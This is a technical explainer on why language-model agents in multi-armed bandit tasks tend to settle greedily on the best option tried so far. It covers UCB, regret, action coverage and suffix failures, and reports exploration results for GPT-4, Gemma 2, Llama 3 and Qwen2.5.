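# Greediness in language-model agents: repeating the best option seen so far and leaving others untried

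## Bandit problems, language-model agents and the meaning of greediness

Greediness is a tendency of agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. When such an agent must choose repeatedly among the same options, and can learn about an option only by choosing it, it often settles on the best of the few it has tried and leaves the rest untested. It therefore misses the best option if that option is among the untested ones. Researchers study greediness mainly in bandit problems, artificial tasks that consist almost entirely of this repeated choice.

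### Five buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, illustrate the task with a prompt about coloured buttons. The prompt casts the model as a bandit algorithm in a room with five buttons: red, green, blue, yellow and orange. Each button pays a random reward around a fixed average, which the prompt does not reveal. The model has 50 presses and must make its total reward as large as it can. Then comes the record so far:

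| Step | Button | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | green | 0.3 |
| 1 | blue | 0.1 |
| 2 | orange | −0.5 |
| 3 | red | 0.5 |
| 4 | green | 0.24 |

A greedy chooser next presses red, which has the highest average so far (0.5, against 0.27 for green). Upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard bandit algorithm, presses yellow, the only button that has not been tried.

There is a good case for trying yellow. With 45 presses left, one disappointing press would reduce the total reward only slightly, while a good button could be pressed 44 more times. Schmied and colleagues drew each button's average from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so an untried button has about a three-in-ten chance of an average above 0.5. Red's 0.5 is also weak evidence of its average, because it comes from a single press, and in the medium-noise version of the task individual rewards vary around the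 button's average with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that presses only red from here on will refine its estimate of red's average without learning anything about yellow's.

In bandit terminology, each button is an action, or arm. The number it returns is the reward, the total of 50 presses is the horizon, and the list of past presses and their rewards is the interaction history. The greedy action is the one with the highest average reward among those already tried, which here is red. Yellow has not been tried, so it has no average and cannot yet be the greedy action, even if its rewards would be higher.

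Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces the name "bandit" to an imagined gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, date the mathematics to the 1930s. An early motivation was the medical trial, where a doctor wants to learn which drug works better without giving too many patients the worse one. Websites now face the same problem when they choose which advert or headline to show.

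*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts bandit problems with passive learning, in which the learner is given a data set. In a bandit problem, the learner's own decisions determine which rewards it observes, so gathering information and earning reward compete for the same choices. Exploration means trying an action to gain information, and exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence.

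### Regret

Total reward is a poor measure of how well an agent did, since some sets of buttons simply pay more than others. Researchers use regret instead, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best action at every step. In the notation of Slivkins, with μ(a) for the true average of action a, μ* for the highest of these averages, and aₜ for the action chosen at step t, regret after T steps is

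R(T) = μ* · T − [ μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T) ]

Suppose yellow's true average is 0.9 and red's is 0.4. Each press of red then adds 0.5 to regret, so pressing red for the remaining 45 steps adds 22.5. The formula uses the true averages rather than the rewards received, so a lucky press does not lower regret. The agent cannot calculate its own regret because only the experimenter, who set the averages, knows them.

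### The UCB rule

UCB gives every action a score and chooses the action with the highest one. In the form that Schmied and colleagues use, the score of action a at step t is

score(a) = average reward of a + α · √( log t / N(a) )

where N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried a, and α is a constant that sets how much weight exploration gets. The first term rewards actions that have paid well. The second is a bonus for actions with a thin record, and it shrinks as the record grows: four times as many tries halve it. The logarithm makes the bonus of a neglected action creep upward as the steps pass, so that UCB never drops an action for good on the strength of a few bad draws.

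The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which, for rewards between 0 and 1, bounds how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. The bound narrows with the square root of the number of observations. The average plus the bonus is therefore roughly the highest true average that is still plausible given the observations. Slivkins calls the principle optimism under uncertainty, which means assuming each action is as good as the observations allow and picking the best on that assumption. An action can score highly because its average is high or because it has been tried few times, and either is a reason to try it.

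An untried action has N(a) = 0, which makes its bonus infinite, so yellow outscores every other button regardless of their past rewards. This is reasonable because, without a single observed reward from yellow, there is no evidence to limit how high its value could be. In practice, the algorithm tries every action once before it starts comparing scores.

A continuation of the example shows the rule at work after that. Suppose that yellow pays 0.2, and set α to 1. After six presses the scores are:

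| Button | Tries | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0.50 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| yellow | 1 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| green | 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 1.22 |
| orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.34 | 0.84 |

UCB now presses red, as a greedy chooser would. If red pays 0.5 again, its bonus drops to 0.99 and its score to 1.49, while yellow's score has risen to 1.59. UCB then presses yellow a second time, whereas the greedy chooser stays on red because its average is more than twice as high.

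UCB gives up some reward by going back to less-tried options, but not much in the long run. Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that the expected regret of a version of UCB grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that even the best strategy's regret grows at least that fast, as *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021) recounts. This is why experiments often judge language models' choices against UCB.

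### How a language model plays

UCB keeps a count and an average for each button, while a language model has only text. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used a setup that later studies have largely followed. The prompt contains the task description and the whole interaction history, and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change during the run. The agent therefore learns about the buttons only by processing that text afresh at every step.

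At each step of the experiment by Schmied and colleagues, a program assembles the instructions and the history into a prompt. The model generates up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and ends with its choice in the form ACTION=X. The program searches the output for that pattern, presses the chosen button, draws a reward and adds a new line to the history, which goes into the next prompt. If the output contains no valid action, the program presses a button at random. This happened on at most about 3 per cent of steps, many of them first steps, when the history was still empty and models often produced ACTION=random.

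The text a model writes before choosing affects its choice. The standard prompt instructs the model to think step by step and keep it short. The reasoning it writes out before its answer is called its chain-of-thought. A second version of the prompt asks for the action alone. Experimenters can also change how the history is presented. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave some models the raw list of presses and others a summary with the number of tries and the average reward for each arm, so that the model didn't have to calculate them.

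At each position, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a separate procedure picks one. An experimenter with access to these probabilities can therefore measure the probability the model gives each button, instead of only observing which one it names. Schmied and colleagues did this by running the model once for every possible action after the same history and recording the action's probability each time. This gives more detail than counting choices, because it distinguishes a model that barely prefers red from one that puts nearly all its probability on red. The results are harder to interpret when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final action then depends on the reasoning as well as the history.

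A language model may also respond to the buttons' labels, which UCB does not use. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, found that informative labels make language models explore less and exploit more, which helps when the labels fit the rewards but severely harms performance when they do not. Colours are fairly neutral labels, but a model could still avoid the yellow button because of the word "yellow". As a check, one of the variants Schmied and colleagues tested reshuffles the labels at every step, so no button keeps its colour.

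### What counts as greediness

Schmied and colleagues define greediness as trying only a few of the available actions and choosing the best of those more often than the evidence warrants. A single press of red in the five-button example doesn't show greediness, since the agent might press yellow next. The researchers therefore look for the pattern over a whole run, mainly through action coverage, the fraction of available actions chosen at least once. The definition describes only behaviour, so the cause could lie in how the model estimates rewards, in how it turns those estimates into choices, or somewhere else.

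Greediness differs from frequency bias, which is the tendency to choose the action that appears most often, regardless of its reward. In the five-button history, a greedy agent would press red, while an agent with frequency bias would press green, the button with the most presses. Schmied and colleagues also distinguish a third fault, the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action in its written reasoning and then chooses another.

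In computer science, "greedy" has long meant taking the best option in the short term. Krishnamurthy and colleagues asked in 2024 whether language models were "too greedy". In April 2025, Schmied and colleagues gave the name "greediness" to a distinct failure, in a paper since published at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference.

The textbook algorithm called Greedy differs slightly from greediness in language models. In the version that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use for comparison, Greedy samples every arm once and then keeps choosing the one with the best average reward. One sample per arm can be too few, but a greedy language model often commits to an arm before it has tried them all.

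Despite its name, greedy decoding is different from greediness in choosing options. It is a way of generating text in which the model always emits the most likely token. Experimenters get it by setting a parameter called temperature to 0, and higher temperatures make less likely tokens appear more often. The temperature does not determine whether the agent explores. If the most likely continuation is ACTION=yellow, greedy decoding produces an exploratory press, and UCB also explores without any randomness. Under ordinary sampling, a model that gives red a probability of 0.95 will still press red 19 times in 20.

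Schmied and colleagues evaluated their models at temperature 0, but work on other models makes it unlikely that this setting was the main cause of the greediness they found. With the most basic prompt used by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 never chose the best of five arms in the second half of 5 out of 10 runs at temperature 0, and 4 out of 10 at temperature 1. Ten runs at each temperature are too few to rule out a modest benefit from random sampling, but sampling did not eliminate the problem. The only set-up in their study in which a model explored well used temperature 0. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports a similar result for two-armed tasks, where a higher temperature mainly changed how the behaviour looked and the underlying rigid strategy persisted.

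Every good strategy ends up choosing the greedy action most of the time, because an agent with good evidence about all the actions has little left to explore. A high share of greedy choices therefore doesn't show that an agent is greedy. In the five-armed test of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, UCB, a good strategy, chose an arm with the highest average so far in 76 per cent of rounds when runs lasted 100 rounds, and in 81 per cent when they lasted 200. A better test of greediness is how much the agent had learned about the alternatives before it settled on one action.

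*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) illustrates the difference. In each of 30 runs, an agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, of which A was the better. UCB tried both peers and then mostly used A. The language-model agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds, so their runs clustered near 50 choices of A or near zero. The runs near 50 look like successful exploitation, but the same early commitment also produced the runs near zero, where the agent stayed with the worse peer until the end.

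## What greedy choice costs and what action coverage measures

A greedy agent can stay with a worse option forever because it gathers no more evidence about the options it has dropped. A two-action calculation shows how this happens and how much reward the agent loses.

### How greedy choice locks in

Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, action B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both otherwise give 0. The agent follows the textbook Greedy algorithm, which first tries each action once. A gives 0 on its only trial with probability 0.3, and B gives 1 with probability 0.5, so both happen with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. In that case, A has an average reward of 0 and B has an average of 1.

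The agent now chooses B. B has already returned a 1, so its average after n trials is at least 1/n and never reaches 0. A's average stays at 0, since only another trial of A could change it. B's average therefore stays higher, the agent never tries A again, and regret grows by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 at every step.

Averaged over all runs, this adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 to regret per step, or 30 after 1,000 steps. The full regret is higher, because the agent can also lock onto B in other ways. If both actions return 0 on their first trial, an agent that breaks ties at random keeps sampling both until one returns 1, and B does so first in five cases out of twelve. That alone raises the chance of permanently locking onto B from 15 to 21 per cent. In another 35 per cent of runs, A returns 1 and B returns 0 on the first trial, and the same arithmetic keeps the agent on A for ever. The agent has then settled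 on the better action, but with no better evidence than it had in the runs where it settled on B.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives a version in which the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy locks onto the worse action with probability at least 0.01, and has no regret after the first two trials with probability 0.81. Lock-in is rarer in this version because the actions are easier to tell apart, although each wrong choice adds 0.8 to expected regret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that Greedy always succeeds when rewards have no noise.

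UCB recovers from the unlucky start. With α set to 1, A's score is its average of 0 plus a bonus of √(log t), which rises without limit as long as A is not tried again. Even if B gave a reward of 1 every time, its score after ten steps would be 1 + √(log 10 / 9) = 1.51, against 1.52 for A, so UCB tries A again by the eleventh step. UCB's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which only doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, whereas the total from a loss of 0.03 per step grows a thousandfold.

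Overman and Bayati (2026) simulated greedy choice with more actions in *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits*. They drew success probabilities for 20 actions uniformly between 0 and 1 and ran each algorithm for 50,000 steps. Greedy's regret averaged 1,056, compared with 102 for Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average reward for each action based on its current uncertainty and chooses the action with the highest draw.

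### When greedy choice does well

Exploration has a price too, and with many actions and few steps it can exceed the price of lock-in. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, proved that greedy choice can come close to the lowest achievable regret under two main conditions:

- The number of actions, k, is at least about √T, where T is the number of steps.
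- Nearly optimal actions are common. In the main case, the chance that an action's average lies within ε of the maximum is proportional to ε, as it is when averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

For rewards of 0 or 1, Greedy's regret is then at most on the order of k or T/k, whichever is larger, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both equal √T when k = √T, and no algorithm can achieve a lower order of regret with that many actions. For other kinds of noise the guarantee is weaker, but regret still grows more slowly than the number of steps once k is large.

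The reason is that an unlucky draw does less damage when good actions are plentiful. Dropping A did so much harm in the two-action example because only B remained. By the bound Bayati and colleagues use, the running average of an action that gives a reward with probability 0.95 or more has at least a one-in-five chance of never falling below 0.9. With 20 such actions, the chance that all of them dip below 0.9 at some point is at most about 1 per cent (0.8 to the power of 20). Greedy will usually have a good action to settle on, and it spends little time on bad ones because it abandons them as soon as their averages drop.

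UCB does poorly in the same conditions. Trying every action once already adds regret proportional to k, and the bonus then makes UCB retry actions that have shown little promise. Bayati and colleagues recommend picking a random subset of actions, about √T of them when rewards are 0 or 1, and ignoring the rest. A good strategy can therefore leave most actions untried.

Jedor and colleagues put the trade-off into a single bound, for averages between 0 and 1:

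R(T) ≤ T · exp(−N ε² / 2) + 3εT + 6K/ε + (sum of the gaps)

Here K is the number of actions, N is the number whose average lies within ε of the best, and an action's gap is the difference between its average and the best one. The bound holds for every positive ε. The first term accounts for the chance that unlucky rewards make Greedy stop choosing all the near-best actions, and it shrinks quickly as N grows. The second is the reward lost by settling on an action slightly below the best, and the rest is the reward lost while ruling out poor ones. If N stays fixed while T increases, the first or the second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound does not rule out the kind of lock-in in the two-action example.

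How well greedy choice performs also depends on the number of steps. In simulations by Jedor and colleagues, Greedy beat UCB when there were many actions and few steps, because it had already settled on a good action while UCB was still in its initial exploration. UCB did better over long horizons, but it sometimes took an extremely large number of steps to overtake Greedy.

Overman and Bayati tested both conditions. Over 50,000 steps, Greedy had much higher regret than Thompson sampling with 20 actions but matched it with 100. In runs of 5,000 steps, making near-best actions scarcer raised Greedy's regret ninefold with 50 actions, from 43 to 389, but only 2.3-fold with 400. They mainly study annealed softmax, a softer rule that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η × its average). The inverse temperature η rises over time, so the rule becomes greedier. It has the same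 guarantee as Greedy when good actions are plentiful. With 20 actions, its regret was 604, compared with 1,056 for Greedy, but this was still about six times that of Thompson sampling.

In all these results Greedy starts by trying every action, or every action in a random subset, which greedy language models often fail to do. Another of Overman and Bayati's experiments comes closer to the models' behaviour by giving every untried action an assumed average and letting the agent choose greedily from the first step. If the assumed average is a neutral ½, the first success raises an action's estimated average to ⅔, and the agent repeats that action for a long time whether or not it is good. If the assumed average is 0.9 and has the weight of one observation, a single failure lowers an action's estimate to 0.45, and the agent moves on to an untried one. How much a greedy agent explores therefore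 depends heavily on what it expects from untried actions.

The bandit tasks of Schmied and colleagues only partly meet the conditions. The tasks last 50 steps, so √T is about 7, and those with 10 and 20 actions count as having many actions. But Schmied and colleagues draw each action's average reward from a normal distribution, where outstanding actions are rare. The best of ten draws is 1.54 on average and the second best is 1.00, so an agent that misses the best action usually loses a good deal of reward.

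### Action coverage and its baselines

As a formula, action coverage at step t is

C(t) = (number of actions with N(a) > 0) / K

with N(a) as in the UCB score and K for the number of available actions. In the five-button example, coverage after each press was 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The last press added nothing because it repeated green. If the agent then pressed red for the other 45 steps, coverage would stay at 0.8.

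Coverage can only rise or stay level, so its level means little without the number of steps and a comparison. The natural comparison is an agent that chooses at random. It misses a given action at one step with probability 1 − 1/K, and at all of t steps with probability (1 − 1/K)ᵗ. Its expected coverage is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵗ

UCB tries a new action at every step until none is left, so it reaches 100 per cent after K steps.

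| Actions | Chooser | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | random | 65% | 88% | 99.5% |
| 10 | UCB | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | random | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 20 | UCB | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The same coverage can mean different things depending on how many steps the agent has taken. Random choice among ten actions reaches 65 per cent coverage after ten steps, so that figure would be unremarkable at that point. An agent still at 65 per cent after 50 steps must have been repeating actions, as the larger models in Schmied and colleagues' study did.

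A random baseline can also apply to a single decision. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports how much each batch of proposed experiments adds to coverage, minus what a random draw from the untested candidates would add given the same history. The correction is necessary because raw gains shrink as the history grows and fewer untried options remain. In the five-button example, a random chooser has a one-in-five chance of pressing yellow at each step, so it would miss yellow in the remaining 45 presses about once in 23,000 runs.

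### What coverage leaves out

In the two-action example, the agent has tried both A and B after two steps, so its coverage stays at 100 per cent for the rest of the run, even though it never chooses the better action again. The textbook Greedy algorithm always reaches full coverage for the same reason. Coverage can hardly vary when there are only two options. In the delegation task of *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, for example, trying each peer once would give full coverage whatever the agent did in the other 48 rounds.

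Action coverage counts an action as tried whether the agent has taken it once or twenty times, so an agent can try every action and still know too little to choose well. If two actions have average rewards 1 apart and each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a single trial of each ranks them in the wrong order about 24 per cent of the time.

High coverage also requires no skill, since the random chooser achieves it. In research tasks too, agents can look everywhere and still reach the wrong answer. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents probe an organism's genes, one experiment at a time, to diagnose a disease. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both probed every gene, but gave the right diagnosis in 53 and 40 per cent of sessions, respectively. GPT-5.1 probed 91 per cent of the genes but was right in only 15 per cent of sessions, while GPT-4.1 probed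 40 per cent and was right in 28 per cent.

Low coverage can be sensible when there are few steps. Suppose that rewards have no noise and that the actions' average rewards come from the standard normal distribution that Schmied and colleagues used. An untried action has an average reward of 0, so an agent that has already found an action with a reward of 0.5 gives up 0.5 on average by trying another. But it may find a better action and use it for all the remaining steps. Trying another action is worthwhile if at least four steps remain. For an agent that has found an action with a reward of 1.4, it is worthwhile only if at least about 40 steps remain, because few actions have a higher reward.

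An agent that stopped exploring once an action gave a reward above 1.4 would try about seven of ten actions on average. Over 50 steps, a policy with 70 per cent coverage can therefore be close to the best. This assumes, in the agent's favour, that it knows how the average rewards are distributed and that one trial reveals an action's true average. In the actual task, the prompt does not give the distribution, and a high first reward may be luck. Still, 100 per cent coverage should not be the standard for every task. With 20 actions and 50 steps, UCB uses 40 per cent of the run just to try each action once, and Schmied and colleagues call 50 steps insufficient for 20 actions.

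Coverage is also only a rough guide to how often an agent misses the best action. If the actions an agent tried did not depend on their quality, it would miss the best one with probability 1 − c at coverage c, or 30 per cent of the time at 70 per cent coverage. Agents that stop after a good reward miss it less often, because a good reward suggests they have found a good action. The agent with the 1.4 rule has 70 per cent coverage but misses the best of its ten actions in about 10 per cent of runs. Noise reduces this advantage, and an agent that stops for reasons unrelated to reward, such as the order of the buttons in the prompt, doesn't have it.

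### Suffix failure and greedy frequency

A suffix failure is a run in which the agent never chooses the best action after a given step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues usually set that step at the halfway point and report the share of runs that fail. A run counts as a failure whether the agent dropped the best action after one bad draw or never tried it, so the measure detects lock-in that coverage misses. Experimenters must know which action is best, and they need many runs because each run gives only a yes or a no.

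Greedy frequency is the share of steps on which the agent chooses the greedy action. It measures how closely the agent follows the averages it has seen, and it doesn't depend on which action is truly best. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) calls the same idea the "exploitation rate".

The table compares four strategies on the five-armed task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in which the best arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.4. Each run lasts 100 steps. The suffix failures and greedy frequencies of Greedy and UCB come from 1,000 simulated runs of each, and the other entries follow from the strategies' rules. The "early committer" tries two arms picked at random and then always takes the one with the higher average reward.

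| Chooser | Coverage | Suffix failures | Greedy frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 100% | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Early committer | 40% | at least 60% | nearly 100% |
| Random | 100% | almost 0% | about 20% |

Coverage distinguishes the early committer from the rest but gives Greedy and UCB the same score. Suffix failures identify both Greedy and the early committer, but the random chooser does better than UCB on this measure. Only its low greedy frequency identifies the random chooser. To detect such even choice directly, Krishnamurthy and colleagues also multiply the share of steps spent on the least-chosen arm by the number of arms. Perfectly even choice scores 1, UCB 0.18 and Greedy 0.05.

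Two of the GPT-4 set-ups show why both measures are useful. When the prompt listed each arm's average, the model chose greedily in 99 per cent of rounds and had suffix failures in 6 of 10 runs. With the most basic prompt, which gave only the raw list of presses, it chose greedily in 52 per cent of rounds, well below UCB, yet still had suffix failures in half its runs. The first result fits greedy lock-in. In the second, the model abandoned the best arm without consistently following the highest average, so greed alone does not describe the failure well.

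Greedy frequency also depends on the history the agent is given. Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave UCB 30-step histories from different sources and used it to make one more choice. It chose greedily 84 per cent of the time after random histories, 66 per cent after its own and 55 per cent after those of Thompson sampling. Comparing two agents on greedy frequency is therefore fair only if they face the same histories. They rarely do in full runs, because each agent produces its own.

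### Dividing the loss

Coverage counts all untried actions equally, although missing a poor one does not hurt the result. Other measures account for the value of what the agent missed. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), which studies agents that take noisy measurements of a set of candidates and then pick one, splits the final shortfall into two parts. Exploration loss is the difference in value between the best candidate overall and the best one the agent measured, and selection loss is the difference between that measured candidate and the one the agent picked.

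Suppose yellow's true average is 0.9, red's is 0.4, and the other three buttons' are lower. An agent that never presses yellow and settles on red has an exploration loss of 0.5 and no selection loss. An agent that presses yellow once, gets a bad draw and settles on red also loses 0.5, but all of it is selection loss. Higher coverage would help only the first agent, since the second needs more trials of the buttons it has already pressed. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) makes a similar split for rewards collected along the way, using the return that optimal exploitation would have produced.

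*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts wasted moves instead of measuring coverage. Its agents move through a grid map in search of hidden tasks, some of which must be done before others. At each step, a program works out which destinations would be useful: unvisited cells, tasks that are ready to complete, or both. It flags a move that brings the agent no closer to any of them, or that adds to its circling over cells it has already visited. The move counts as an exploration error if only unvisited cells were useful, as an exploitation error if only known tasks were, and as both if both kinds of destination were useful. Unlike coverage, this method does not penalise an agent for leaving cells unvisited once it knows where the goal is and can complete it.

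Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success rate, while the logarithm of the exploitation error explained 0.6 per cent. Park and colleagues attribute this partly to the experiment's design, since an agent has to discover tasks before it can complete them. The maps also have no noisy rewards, so one bad draw cannot mislead an agent there, as it can with the two actions whose average rewards are 0.7 and 0.5.

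## How many options models try in bandit experiments

Early bandit experiments with language models measured how often an agent abandoned the best option. A year later, Schmied and colleagues tested open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba and counted how many options the agents tried.

### GPT-4 and the one prompt that worked

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested three models in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. To make sure that their findings did not depend on one wording, they varied five features of the prompt:

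- The story is about pressing buttons or about showing adverts to users.
- The framing is neutral or hints that the agent needs to explore.
- The history is a raw list of steps or a summary with each arm's average.
- The model names one arm or gives a probability for each, from which a program then draws.
- The model answers at once or reasons in writing first.

Five features with two settings each make 32 prompts. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on all of them. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much to run, so they tested it on only ten representative combinations of prompt and temperature, with ten runs each.

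The most basic prompt presents the arms as buttons, with neutral framing and a raw history, and has the model choose a single arm without reasoning. The table shows GPT-4's results with this prompt and variations of it, on the five-armed task over 100 steps at temperature 0.

| Prompt | Runs with a suffix failure | Average tries of the least-chosen arm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Basic, with a hint to explore | 7 of 10 | 1.0 |
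| Basic, with a summarised history | 6 of 10 | 1.4 |
| Basic, with written reasoning | 5 of 10 | 1.8 |
| All three changes | 3 of 10 | 1.8 |
| All three, plus a closing reminder to reason | 0 of 10 | 6.6 |

UCB tried its least-chosen arm 3.6 times on average. With the basic prompt, GPT-4's average was below one, so in at least three of the ten runs it left at least one arm untried, even though it had 100 steps and only five arms to try.

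In a longer test of 500 steps, GPT-4 with the basic prompt did worse, with suffix failures in more than 60 per cent of 20 runs. In most runs, it chose the best arm either a handful of times or nearly always. Such failures are easy to miss in short experiments that measure only reward. Over 100 steps, GPT-4's median reward with the same prompt was higher than UCB's because rewards vary so much by luck, but over 500 steps it was well below UCB's.

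Of all the combinations tested, only GPT-4 with the hint, the summary, written reasoning and the closing reminder explored well. The reminder mattered because GPT-4 did not reliably reason in writing when only the opening instructions asked for it. In a further 40 runs of 200 steps, this prompt produced one suffix failure, compared with about five when the history was a raw list. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that summarising the history for the model was important. The difference could be chance, although the raw-list version also stuck with single arms for longer.

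When prompts asked for probabilities, GPT-4 kept choosing all the arms about equally often, so it avoided suffix failures but collected much less reward than the bandit algorithms. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did much worse. An easier task had four arms, where the best arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. On that task, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts even though it chose greedily most of the time, because a little exploration is enough when the gap is that wide.

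Krishnamurthy and colleagues also describe a later study by another group in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o both succeeded at the same five-armed task. The prompt asked for reasoning and probabilities, and it listed past results adjusted for how likely the agent had been to choose each arm. Without the adjustment, GPT-4o had suffix failures and GPT-4 chose too evenly. In both studies, the models explored well only when a program had already processed the history.

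### Coverage with ten and twenty buttons

Schmied and colleagues measured action coverage in Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). Each model played 64 bandit problems with 10 coloured buttons and 64 with 20, both with and without written reasoning. Every run lasted 50 steps.

With ten buttons and written reasoning, the 2B model tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average, and the 9B and 27B models tried 65 per cent. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25 per cent, or two to three buttons in 50 presses, so size made a difference only when the models could reason before choosing. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45 per cent.

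The models stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps. With ten buttons, an agent that pressed them at random would need only about five steps to try as many different buttons as the 2B model did in its whole run. With 20 buttons, it would need about 12 steps to match the largest models.

As the 1.4 rule showed, an agent can leave three of ten buttons untried and still do well if it stops trying new ones because it has found a good one. With ten buttons, the Gemma models did much better than random choice, but their regret stayed high compared with UCB's, which suggests that they stopped for worse reasons.

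Coverage does not show which button a model keeps pressing, so low coverage could result from frequency bias as well as greediness. In a separate test, Schmied and colleagues found a strong frequency bias in the 2B model. The 27B model had largely lost this bias and mostly chose the action with the highest reward, so greediness is a better explanation for its low coverage than for the 2B model's.

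### Checks on the coverage result

Schmied and colleagues ran the 2B and 27B models for 100 steps with ten buttons, and coverage remained flat. Stopping exploration early can be reasonable with only 50 steps, but a model that stopped for that reason should explore more when given 100. It is therefore unlikely that the models were adjusting how much they explored to the number of steps left.

The researchers tried three orders for the parts of the 2B model's prompt, which were the task, the instructions for the answer, and the history. Putting the history first gave the worst results without written reasoning, and putting it last, as in the main experiment, gave the best results with reasoning. Coverage levelled off after a handful of steps in every version.

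Invalid answers cannot explain the low coverage either, because the program replaced them with random presses, which can only increase coverage. Without written reasoning, each Gemma model averaged one invalid answer per run, and the program chose one of the two or three buttons tried in those runs. The 27B model with reasoning gave no invalid answers.

The plateau also appeared in Meta's Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Written reasoning raised coverage considerably in both families. The table gives each family's highest coverage with 20 coloured buttons, and the number of steps random choice would need to reach it.

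| Family | Highest coverage after 50 steps | Buttons tried | Steps needed by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65% | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 | 45% | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 35% | 7 | 8 |

Llama 3 70B, the largest model in the study, had the highest coverage, but larger models did not always have higher coverage than smaller ones. With ten buttons, Qwen2.5 7B had about ten percentage points more coverage than the 14B version. The two smaller Llama models tended to try fewer buttons than Gemma and Qwen models of similar size. Schmied and colleagues suggest that differences in training data or later tuning may explain these results, but they did not test this.

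In every run with ten buttons and no written reasoning, the small model Qwen2.5 3B tried five different buttons and then kept pressing one of them, leaving the other five untried. It did this regardless of the rewards from the first five. If it had stopped exploring because it had found a good button, it would have stopped earlier in some runs than in others.

### Colours and numbers

The wording of the task had a large effect on the 27B model. Schmied and colleagues repeated the test with numbered arms instead of coloured buttons, keeping the same kind of rewards and 50 steps.

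| Gemma 2 27B, with written reasoning | 10 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured buttons | 65% | about 45% |
| Numbered arms | almost 90% | 60% |

With ten actions, the same model left three or four options untried in one version and about one option untried in the other. A figure such as 65 per cent therefore describes a model with a particular prompt, and is weak evidence of how much that model can explore in general.

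Numbers may raise coverage because they have a natural order, so a model can easily work through them in sequence. But the two prompts also describe different scenarios, with one placing the model in a room with buttons and the other having it interact with arms. Either difference could have raised coverage.

Models still left many actions untried with the numbers. The 27B model tried 60 per cent of 20 actions in 50 steps, while random choice would cover 92 per cent. Without written reasoning, coverage stayed low with numbers too.

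### Are 50 steps enough for 20 buttons?

With 20 buttons, the 9B and 27B models had lower regret than UCB over 50 steps. If trying fewer buttons led to this better result, it is hard to call that behavior a failure.

Schmied and colleagues call the models' advantage an artefact of the short run. They limited the number of steps because longer histories need more memory during training. They say the general trend is still visible with 20 buttons.

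A calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose that rewards have no noise, so that one press reveals a button's value, and that the buttons' averages come from the study's normal distribution. One agent tries every button and then keeps pressing the best. The other tries as many buttons as the larger Gemma models did, picked without regard to reward, and then keeps pressing the best of those. Their expected regret is:

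| Buttons | Steps | Tries all of them | Stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | 31 |
| 20 | 50 | 37 | 33 |
| 20 | 100 | 37 | 52 |

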